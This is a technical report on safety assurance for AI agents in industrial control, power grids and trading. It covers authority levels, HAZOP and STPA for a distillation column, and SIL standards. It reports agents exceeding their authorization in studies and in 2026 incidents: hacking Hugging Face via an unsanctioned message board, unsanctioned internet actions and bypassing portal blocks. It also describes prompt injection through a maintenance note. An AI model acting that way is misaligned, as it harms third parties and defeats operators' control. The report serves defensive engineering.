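# Safety assurance for AI agents in industrial control, power grids and financial trading

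## AI agents in plants, grids and markets, and what safety assurance means

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Chemical plants, railways and aircraft makers have done this for decades. This report covers newer systems, software agents built on machine learning. An operator may want to give such an agent some control over a valve, a transmission line or a stream of orders to an exchange. Engineers developed most assurance methods for equipment whose behaviour they could write down in advance. They can do this only partly, or not at all, for an agent, which causes most of the difficulty in assuring one.

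### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses a machine-learning model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, often in several steps and by calling other programs, known as tools. Some definitions are much wider. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as cited by oneM2M, a partnership for machine-communication standards, counts any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which would seem to include a thermostat. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) requires at least one AI model in the software. This narrower definition is more useful here because the model is the part that is hard to assure.

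In most current agents that model is a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five partner agencies co-wrote, lists the other usual parts as tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. It highlights agents' ability to work on underspecified objectives, where someone sets a goal such as minimising a server's downtime and leaves the steps open. It also gives a hypothetical example of an agent that meets its goal of keeping a system running in a way nobody wanted, by disabling security updates because they need reboots.

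A fixed control program has no such gap. An engineer writes the rules, often in ladder logic (a graphical language modelled on relay circuits), and the controller runs through them many times a second. The same inputs in the same state give the same output. A conventional trading algorithm is usually a fixed program too, such as one that uses a formula to split a large purchase into small orders over an afternoon. The algorithm's owner may not foresee how the market will respond, but can read the rules in the code.

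A learned controller trained for one task, such as a neural network that sets fan speeds in a cooling tower, is harder to interpret because its internal numbers come from training and not from an engineer's choices. It still takes a known list of measurements and returns a known kind of output at each cycle, so its designers can bound that output. An agent may not have such fixed inputs and outputs. It might query the maintenance records, run a simulation and then propose something that nobody had listed. LLM engineers also usually build in some randomness, according to joint guidance on AI in industrial settings from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, so identical inputs can produce different answers.

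*A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for agents in energy systems, makes a similar distinction. Existing optimisers, learned controllers and language models in these systems each do one designated task, and none of them initiates or plans. People decide which problem to pose, sort out cases with no feasible solution and turn an answer into switching orders in the right sequence. An agent would take over some of that work.

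Most existing safety standards were written for specified, engineered systems. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that safety depends on, and it best fits fixed programs. Standards for AI don't fill the gap because, as CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate observe, they mostly address ordinary office and business computing. Financial rules are broader, at least on paper. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article for FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, Ruppert writes that FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral, so they already apply to agents. He also warns that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that supervisors assume. Firms can't simply apply their rules for staff to agents, since controls designed for people do not always work for software.

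### From measurement to action

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment. A distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, has a control system typical of a plant. Sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow. A controller compares each reading with a setpoint, the target value, and moves an actuator, usually a valve, to close the difference. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times for control loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A supervisory system above the controllers sends them setpoints and shows operators the state of the process. An agent that tunes the column would most naturally work at this layer, changing the setpoints that ordinary controllers then follow.

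A separate protection system, called a safety instrumented system, runs alongside the everyday controls. It typically has its own sensors, logic and valves, and when a reading crosses a preset threshold, it brings the column to a safe state, in which the equipment can rest without danger. Engineers keep the two systems separate so that a fault in the everyday controls cannot disable the protection. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two systems communicate, or combine them in one device, so an engineer has to check at each site whether the systems are independent.

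In a power grid, the chain covers a whole region. Instruments at substations send readings, or telemetry, to a control centre, which in NIST's example polls them at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds. An energy management system, a set of programs at the control centre, uses these readings to estimate the state of the network and calculate what would happen if a line or generator failed. An operator, often called a dispatcher, then decides what to switch. A protective relay that detects a short circuit opens its breaker locally, because a round trip through the control centre would take too long.

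Grid faults can also spread to other infrastructure. In an example from NIST, a control centre loses the microwave link it uses for monitoring and control. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance grows into a blackout that reaches refineries and water treatment works.

In a market, a trader or program uses a strategy to decide what to buy or sell. An order system turns the decision into a message with a price and a quantity. A risk check, or pre-trade control, can block that message before it reaches the venue, which is the exchange or similar platform that matches buyers with sellers. The risk check is roughly equivalent to the protection system in a plant, although it cannot affect orders that have already passed through it.

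Engineers often classify industrial equipment with the Purdue model, which runs from field devices (level 0) through local controllers (1), local supervisory systems (2) and site-wide systems (3) up to business networks (4 and 5). According to CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. An LLM agent that changes setpoints therefore acts well below the levels where LLMs are typically used.

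The sectors differ most in what happens after something goes wrong. The entries below describe typical cases, and individual sites or trading desks may differ.

| | Plant | Grid | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Minutes or hours for a slow drift, seconds for a fast upset | Minutes for many overloads, a fraction of a second for a short circuit | Often seconds or less once orders flow automatically |
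| Safe state | Usually a shutdown: heat off, feed closed, pressure under control | Supply continues and breakers isolate the faulty part | No new orders, no open orders, people in charge of what the firm still holds |
| Can anyone undo the action? | The setpoint, yes; a release or a spoiled batch, no | The switch position, usually; the effects of an outage, no | An unfilled order, yes; a completed trade, usually only by an opposite trade at a new price |
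| Who suffers harm | Workers, neighbours, the environment, the owner | Customers, line crews, services that need electricity | The firm, its clients, other traders |
| Who approves | The control-room operator for an action, process and safety engineers for a change of system | The dispatcher for an action, operations and protection engineers for a change of system | The trader for an order, risk and compliance staff for a change of system |

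The safe state deserves the most attention, because people tend to overlook that switching an agent off is not always a safe option. Shutting down a plant mostly works, but it costs money and has its own dangers. A power grid's customers would not accept a shutdown. A trading firm can cancel every open order within moments and still own a large position that loses value by the minute.

### How far an agent may go

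An authority level states how far an agent may go. Five are enough for all three sectors.

| Authority level | Plant | Grid | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Summarises the column's temperatures for the next shift | Groups alarms by likely cause | Summarises the firm's positions |
| Recommend | Suggests a new setpoint, which the operator enters | Suggests a switching sequence, which the dispatcher carries out | Suggests a trade, which the trader enters |
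| Act after approval | Writes the setpoint once the operator accepts it | Sends the switching command once the dispatcher confirms it | Sends the order once the trader releases it |
| Act within fixed limits | Moves the setpoint inside a band that engineers chose | Adjusts voltage equipment within a fixed range | Places orders below fixed limits on size and price |
| Act without fixed limits | Chooses any setpoint | Switches any line it can reach | Trades any product in any size |

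An agent that acts after approval is technically very different from one that only recommends, though the two look alike to the operator, who says yes in both cases. The agent that acts holds a live connection through which it can change something, and a software fault or an intruder could use that connection without approval. Participants in a NIST workshop of about 140 experts suggested classifying agents' tools by whether they can have write permission, how severe the possible harm is, and whether anyone can reverse it.

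*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. There are now several five-step scales for AI agents, and their numbers do not line up, so an operator learns very little from "level 3" in a vendor's brochure unless the vendor names the scale. Feng and colleagues define their levels by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes close to the levels in the table, but its top level covers an agent that passes authority on to other agents. Its A3 means acting autonomously within bounds, whereas A3 in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) means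 carrying out a workflow under human supervision.

Some scales, such as the one in *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), rank agents by what they can accomplish, from assisting with a tool to improving themselves. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at an ExxonMobil engineering company, argue that an agent's ability should be kept separate from its permission, just as an employee who is able to do a job may still need a signature first. In their procedure, a capability assessment sets a ceiling, and the organisation then picks an allowed level at or below it, based on the risk and how much accountability it will accept. This seems right, and it means that a better model does not automatically get more authority. But permissions need firmer enforcement than the agent's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that LLM agents may bypass such instructions to reach their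 objectives.

A signature also does not make an action easier to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. Zheng and colleagues class a code change in a version-controlled repository as reversible and control commands to a chemical process as irreversible. The second classification is perhaps a little too strong, because an operator can undo a small setpoint change and a slow column will often return to its earlier state. But gas released through a relief valve will not come back, and the command that led to its release may have looked just as small.

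### The vocabulary of assurance

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as excess pressure in the column. Risk combines how likely the harmful event is with how bad its consequences would be. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, such as closing the steam valve when the pressure gets too high. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working when needed. A thicker vessel wall also protects people, but it isn't functional safety. Standards grade safety functions by how reliable they must be. These terms come from work on physical equipment. NIST's definition of safety covers death, injury, illness, and damage to property and the environment, so applying it to trading losses stretches it, though it works reasonably well if the hazard is something like a flood of mistaken orders.

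Verification means checking, by review, analysis or test, that a system meets its specification. This is manageable for the steam valve, because engineers can simulate a pressure above the threshold and see whether the valve closes in time. For an agent meant to run the column cheaply, the specification may not determine the right action in a given state, and good behaviour in tested states is weaker evidence about behaviour in untested ones. The worry is systematic failure, which originates in the design, specification or training and recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. Running two copies of the same agent gives little protection against it, because both have the same flaw.

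Certification is a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A certificate for the valve's logic could be part of the evidence in the column's safety case, but it wouldn't show that the valve is large enough for this column or that the agent doesn't interfere with it. A safety case can also use evidence that no standard covers, which makes it attractive for assessing agents but also makes a bad case easier to write.

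Security is protection against people who read, change or block what they should not, while safety is protection against harm from any cause. The two can conflict. A login screen that locks after a few idle minutes is sensible in an office but dangerous when an operator has to stop a pump. Under NIST's rule for OT, a security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Agents also tie security and safety more closely together. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Instructions hidden in a maintenance note, for example, could cause an agent to raise a setpoint. A hazard analysis that looks only for faulty parts would miss this, because no component has broken and nobody has stolen a password.

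## Deciding what the agent may do and analysing its hazards

An operator should settle the agent's task, permissions and operating envelope (the range of states and actions within which it may work) before anyone chooses a model. If the model comes first, the vendor's demonstration tends to define the task, and the permissions grow to fit whatever the demonstration needed. A written brief also lets the team check each new version of the model against the same requirements.

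### The column and the agent's brief

A hypothetical distillation column shows what such a brief contains. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. If the steam makes vapour faster than the condenser can condense it, the pressure climbs. Too much pressure could open the relief valve and release flammable vapour or, in the worst case, burst the vessel.

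The agent's task is to find the lowest steam flow that keeps the bottom product at least 99% pure. More steam boils the liquid harder, which makes this product purer. The agent changes only the steam flow setpoint. A real agent would probably also adjust the reflux, the condensed liquid that flows back into the top, but steam flow can cause over-pressure more directly. The pressures below are in bar above atmospheric pressure, and one bar is roughly the air pressure at sea level.

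| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Steam setpoint in normal running | 10 tonnes an hour |
| Band open to the agent | 9 to 11 tonnes an hour |
| Largest single change | 0.2 tonnes an hour |
| Shortest time between changes | 15 minutes, so at most 96 changes a day |
| Oldest reading the agent may act on | 60 seconds |
| Lowest cooling-water flow for any increase | 90% of normal |
| Normal pressure | 2.0 bar |
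| Pressure above which the agent may not act | 2.2 bar |
| Operator's high-pressure alarm | 2.5 bar |
| Protection system shuts off the steam | 3.0 bar |
| Relief valve opens (the vessel's design pressure) | 3.5 bar |

An agent that went wrong at 10 tonnes an hour would need five changes, taking at least an hour, to reach the top of its band, which gives an operator time to notice. But the band alone doesn't make the column safe. With full cooling, 11 tonnes an hour might raise the pressure only to 2.1 bar, while with half the cooling water gone, the ordinary 10 tonnes could trip the column. Because a permitted steam rate can be unsafe in some conditions, the envelope has to cover pressure and cooling water as well as steam.

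The brief should also name things the agent may not do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write each task as an "authorization contract" with an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. For the column, that list might include changing an alarm limit or editing a maintenance record. No such list can be complete, so permissions should let the agent write to one thing and give it no access to anything else.

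### Why credentials matter more than the prompt

Engineers should put all of these limits in the prompt, because it helps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents given harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, did more than the user had asked. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of paired scenarios when the prompt did not state what the user consented to, and in 0.0% when it did. The reported statistics imply about 76 pairs, and zero oversteps in 76 trials is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

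The software around the model made an even larger difference. In the same experiments, three products that let the agent act fairly freely had overstepping rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for one that pauses to ask. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left access controls open to see whether agents would stay within their instructions. They ran 286 tasks with four models in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), each at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and higher reasoning effort barely changed the rate. The rate was almost the same in completed tasks, 19.1%, so plant operators who checked only steam use and purity would miss this kind of failure. In matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary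 task pressures (23.5%) than when given planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a defence against prompt injection would leave much of the problem in place.

These rates don't transfer to a plant. The tasks were short, none of the ten domains was industrial control, and the judges looked only for actions on each contract's list, so they may have missed others. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% versus 21.6%), but consulting may not be the cause.

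A team also can't learn much by asking the agent whether it would respect a limit. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites work by Cartagena and Teixeira showing that a model that refuses a harmful request in text may still carry it out through a tool.

Whether an agent can succeed in doing something outside its brief depends on its credentials, though the prompt affects how often it tries. In the column's design, the agent's account can write only one value, and it must do so through a gateway, a small conventional program that rejects any number outside the band. The account cannot reach the alarm limits, the protection system or the agent's own logs. It also appears in those logs under a separate identity from any person or ordinary machine, as CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise.

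Credentials help only if the interface checks them properly. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent had already done so by cancelling a stranger's booking, which it could not undo. The booking system checked that a user was allowed to make reservations, but not whose reservation the user was cancelling. An old control system may well have similar gaps that no human operator had a reason to find.

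Several banks are also restricting their agents' credentials, limiting how long agents can run and keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, according to unnamed sources cited in Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

### HAZOP

Once the brief is written, the team can ask how the arrangement might cause harm. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the process. Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, and it is still the usual choice in process plants.

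A team of process engineers, operators and instrument specialists divides the plant's drawings into sections called nodes and writes down what each node should do. The node at the bottom of the column, for example, might be meant to boil the liquid with 9 to 11 tonnes of steam an hour at about 2.0 bar. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with process variables such as flow, pressure, temperature and level. For each combination that makes physical sense, it records the possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action.

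"More" with "flow" means more steam than intended. This could happen because the valve sticks open, the flow meter reads low, or the agent raises the setpoint. The pressure would then climb, and the safeguards are an alarm at 2.5 bar and a trip at 3.0 bar. "Less" flow of cooling water also raises the pressure, even if the steam flow stays the same. "Less" flow of steam makes the product impure, which costs money but injures no one. The word "operability" in "hazard and operability study" refers to problems of this kind.

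HAZOP traces physical consequences well because the participants know the plant. It is weaker at analysing the agent, which tends to be listed as just another cause. An entry such as "Agent raises setpoint" omits why the agent might do so and in which states it would matter, and a team that stops there will probably write a vague safeguard.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with how a system is controlled. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's accident model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises that model as holding that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken component. This suits the agent because the column could over-pressure while every sensor, valve and program works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects,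 and lecture slides by Thomas (2020) set out its four steps.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the column, the losses are injury, a release of vapour and damage to the plant, and the hazard is pressure above 3.5 bar.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. Engineers set the agent's limits, and the operator can override or disconnect it. The agent sends a setpoint to the gateway, the gateway passes it to the steam controller, and the controller moves the valve. Readings travel back up the same chain. The drawing should include every connection the agent's credentials allow, even those nobody plans to use.

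The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. For each command, the team asks when harm could follow if a controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it too early or too late, stops it too soon, or applies it too long. JASA (2025), a Japanese association for embedded systems, advises teams to wait until the next step to ask whether each unsafe action is realistic. A team can drop one that plainly cannot happen if it records why.

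Each entry then gives a constraint that is roughly its opposite. The table shows these constraints for the column, and also has one row each for a grid switching agent and an agent that sends orders to an exchange.

| System | Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | Not given | The agent leaves the steam setpoint high while the pressure climbs past 2.2 bar | Above 2.2 bar, a fixed program cuts the setpoint to 9 tonnes an hour and blocks the agent |
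| Column | Wrongly given | The agent raises the setpoint while the condenser is short of cooling water | The gateway rejects any increase while cooling-water flow is below 90% of normal |
| Column | Too early or too late | The agent raises the setpoint again before the column has responded to the last change | The gateway rejects any change within 15 minutes of the previous one |
| Column | Stopped too soon or applied too long | An increase made for a brief rise in feed stays in place after the feed has fallen | Any setpoint above 10 tonnes an hour lapses to 10 after two hours |
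| Grid | Too early or too late | The agent opens a line for maintenance before the parallel line that must take its load is back in service | The switching system blocks the command until telemetry shows the parallel line in service with enough spare capacity |
| Market | Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent keeps sending orders after the venue's confirmations stop arriving, and buys the same shares several times | The order system blocks new orders when confirmations are late and counts every unconfirmed order as filled |

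None of these constraints depends on the agent's cooperation. A fixed program handles the pressure response in the top row because CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate say LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology.

In the final step, the team works out how each unsafe action or hazard could occur. Thomas (2025) sorts these loss scenarios by the part of the control loop that fails. The agent could see that cooling water is low and raise the steam anyway. A stuck flow meter could show normal cooling when there is very little. The agent's command to reduce steam could fail to reach the valve. Or the command could arrive but the column could respond badly because a dirty condenser removes less heat than the water flow suggests. Each scenario needs a different remedy. For example, a better model would help if the agent misjudges accurate readings,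 but not if the condenser is dirty.

### What an LLM agent adds

A controller chooses its actions from a process model, an internal picture of the thing it controls, and Thomas (2013) observes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. An ordinary steam controller's picture consists of a few numbers that an engineer can list. An LLM agent's picture consists of whatever is in its context, including readings, maintenance notes, search results and its own earlier text. It can go wrong in more ways, and the analysis should consider at least these:

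- The agent may invent data. If the purity analyser returns nothing, an LLM can fill the gap with a plausible figure and reason from it. The gateway therefore needs to take its readings straight from the plant and not from the agent's message.
- Inputs go stale. A cooling-water reading from 10:00 remains in the agent's context at 10:20, and the agent may treat it as current. A program outside the model has to enforce the 60-second limit.
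- Instructions can arrive inside data, like the hidden text in the maintenance note that the previous section described. Every source of text that the agent reads is a possible source of commands, and belongs on the control diagram.
- Output varies from run to run, so passing a test once in a dangerous state is weak evidence.
- The agent may reach its goal by means that nobody requested. The column's agent could save steam by asking the maintenance team to recalibrate the purity analyser so that it reads higher.
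- Errors carry across steps. If the agent misreads kilograms as tonnes early on, every later step may be sound reasoning from a false start. An operator who sees only the final proposal and its tidy justification will have trouble catching the mistake.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

An analyst might be tempted to leave out unrequested means as too speculative. Several cases from 2026 make that hard to defend.

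In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood Research contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days. OpenAI called the actions unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

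The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a case that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model accounted for 17 of these actions. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

The remaining case involved a more ordinary task. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed blocks that should have stopped it. The portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government's own systems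 did not detect the breach, which it heard about on 10 September.

None of this gives a failure rate for the column. AISI ran its tests with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off, and it cautions that it saw few events under very specific conditions. An agent with one write permission has far fewer ways to exceed its scope. Among products already in use, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 incidents of AI systems acting against users' intentions or hiding what they had done. But ITWeb explains that the count comes from about 183,000 transcripts that users chose to share publicly, so it can't provide a rate either. The cases do show that an agent can exceed its scope without an attacker or a broken component, which is reason enough to include scope overrun in the analysis.

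AISI attributes some of the overstepping to a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not explicitly told them not to, since it had not previously been clear that models needed such an instruction. For the column, this suggests treating an unattainable goal as a hazard. The brief should already specify that if a change in the feed makes 99% purity impossible even at 11 tonnes of steam, the agent reports that it cannot meet the target, the setpoint returns to 10 tonnes, and an operator takes over.

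### What the methods miss

STPA's questions cover the ways a known command can be unsafe fairly well. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a slightly longer checklist that covers much the same problems: actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Gaps are more likely in the lists of commands and situations. Analysts think of situations from experience, and they may never have seen a dirty condenser, a hot day and an unusual feed together.

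The list of commands is easier to control. The column's agent has one command, which takes one number. An agent with an email account or a general command line has no finite list of commands. In practice, the team has to remove tools until it can write down everything that the remaining ones can do. However, an agent that can only output a number between 9 and 11 has lost much of the flexibility that made an LLM attractive, and some operators will find that a conventional optimiser would serve them as well.

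Turning hazards into constraints can also produce statements that nobody can check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most capable AI models, derives a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. The aim is reasonable, but an engineer can test the constraint only if someone has measured those capabilities, and the July incidents surprised the organisations that ran the tests. A constraint such as "The gateway rejects any increase while cooling-water flow is below 90% of normal" is much narrower, and a technician can test it in an afternoon.

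LLMs can help with the analysis, although the published evidence is thin. In the experiments in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), an LLM drafted unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and a human expert judged the answers mostly correct and useful. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* likewise found LLMs effective at working through its checklist, and leaves the review to practitioners. But the expert's judgement covers only the entries the LLM produced, and omissions matter most in a hazard analysis.

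*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to LLM-assisted analysis tools and finds hazards in the tools. For example, a tool might issue a report while validation errors remain open, or attribute two parts of one analysis to different versions of the model. A tampered description of the system can steer the whole analysis, much as a tampered maintenance note can steer the agent. Using the same model to run the column and to analyse its hazards would be especially unwise, because it may well overlook the same things in both jobs.

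## Finding which certification standards and laws apply

The hazard analysis contains most of the information an operator needs to find the applicable rules, because functional safety standards classify equipment by what happens when it fails. The analysis should show whether the agent performs a safety function. If it doesn't, the operator has to determine whether the agent can cause a demand on one by pushing the process to a point where the protection has to act. Some agents do neither and only give advice.

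An agent that decided when to shut off the column's steam would perform a safety function, and the functional safety standards would apply to it in full. The agent in the running example does not, because a separate protection system shuts off the steam at 3.0 bar whatever the agent is doing. But the agent sets the steam flow, which drives the pressure, so it can cause a demand on the protection system. The rate of accidents is roughly the rate of demands multiplied by the protection's probability of failure on demand (PFD), according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. If a protection function has a PFD of 0.005 and faces one demand every ten years, it will fail when needed about once in 2,000 years. If a badly behaved agent raises the rate to one demand every two years, the same protection will fail when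 needed about once in 400 years.

An agent that only advises can still affect safety. The plant's safety calculations may assume that an operator will respond to the alarm at 2.5 bar. If that operator relies on the agent to explain alarms, a wrong explanation could defeat this safeguard. An agent that summarises last month's steam use does not create this risk.

### What a safety integrity level covers

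IEC 61511 adapts the general standard, IEC 61508, for the process industries. Manufacturers mostly use IEC 61508 when they develop and certify products such as pressure sensors and safety controllers. Plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 to combine those products into a working protection system. The column's owner would therefore work mainly with IEC 61511, while a vendor that wanted to sell a certified AI component would need IEC 61508.

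Both standards grade safety functions with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The level applies to a single function, such as shutting off the steam at high pressure, and not to a whole plant or controller. The standards measure a function by its PFD if it has to act less than once a year on average (low-demand mode), and by its rate of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously. Lundteigen gives the bands below, and the last column converts the hourly rates into years.

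| SIL | Low demand: PFD | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 11,000 to 110,000 years |

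These numbers mainly describe random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will corrode or circuit will burn out, but the failure rate across thousands of similar parts is fairly steady, so engineers can estimate it from field records. They can reduce the risk with duplicate parts and regular tests. A systematic failure, such as one caused by an engineer typing a threshold of 30 bar where the design needs 3.0, will recur on every demand until someone corrects the number. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, functional safety shifted its focus towards systematic failures as software replaced hardwired logic.

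To address such mistakes, the standards prescribe how people should specify, design, review and test the system, with stricter methods at higher levels. They don't require a failure rate for these mistakes. A SIL 3 claim therefore combines a calculated number for the hardware with a record of disciplined design work, and that record is the hardest part to produce for a learned model.

IEC 61511 also limits the reliability an owner can claim for an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard. In estimating how often the system will place demands on the safety system, the owner may not assume a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. An agent that adjusts setpoints belongs to this ordinary control layer, so its owner could not claim a lower rate even with good test results. The committee wrote the rule with conventional controllers in mind,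 so an agent may well fail dangerously more often than that.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not ban AI, though engineers sometimes say it does. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, Part 3 (the software part) is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at any higher level. The entry in the software architecture table is narrower than AI in general. It is called "artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it covers programs that diagnose and correct faults in a running system, and it probably reflects the expert systems of the 1990s. A developer can still use a "not recommended" technique by recording the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. Removing the entry would not help a learned model much, because the rest of Part 3 assumes software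 that people specify and write.

The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to be published early in 2027 (*Standards Development*). National committees have until 13 November 2026 to vote on the final text of Part 1, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and IEC gives the same date for Part 3. The new Part 1 clarifies how AI fits into its scope, largely by referring readers to outside guidance. The listed changes to Part 3 do not mention AI.

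BSI, the British standards body, posted a 2025 draft for comment under the same title, and it shows what this clarification might look like. The draft divides software into technology classes. Part 1 would apply to class I software as it stands, and to class II only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft gives no way to apply Part 1 to class III software, although a SIL could still apply to the hardware that runs it. The corresponding line in the draft of Part 3, also posted by BSI, lists classes II and III without conditions. The two drafts don't seem to agree, so a developer should wait for the published wording before relying on either.

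### TR 5469

The technology classes come from TR 5469, which covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in control of equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It contains only guidance, not requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. But Ladkin points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts and other outsiders treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

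TR 5469 assigns each application a usage level based on how the AI relates to the safety function. The definitions below follow the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of TR 5469, but the examples are new.

| Usage level | How the AI relates to the safety function | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to shut off the steam |
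| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for drifting sensors in the protection system |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model generates the shut-off logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A model helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model changes how often the protection has to act |
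| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation and control of its behaviour | A model forecasts steam costs on an isolated computer |

The technology class depends on whether anyone knows how to assure the AI. In class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In class II they are not, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. In class III, nobody knows a suitable set of methods. Calling a system AI doesn't determine its class. For example, a formula that predicts purity from temperature and steam flow could be class I even if software fitted its coefficients to data, provided that engineers can check those coefficients against known chemistry. One product can contain components of different classes. The ordinary code libraries underneath a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II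 or III.

TR 5469 has no route to an acceptable risk for class III at levels A1 to C, but at level D existing methods apply to every class. An LLM is most likely class III, so whether the column's agent has a route to an acceptable risk depends almost entirely on whether it is at level C or level D.

Level C seems to fit, because the report's example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The gateway stops the agent from raising the steam when cooling is already short, but the agent may have chosen 11 tonnes an hour just before the cooling fails, which would leave the column closer to a trip than 10 tonnes would. To argue for level D, engineers could calculate the demand rate as if the setpoint were always at the worst value in the permitted band. If the protection is adequate even then, the agent's choices inside the band no longer matter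 to the calculation. The argument then depends on the gateway, a conventional program that existing standards can cover.

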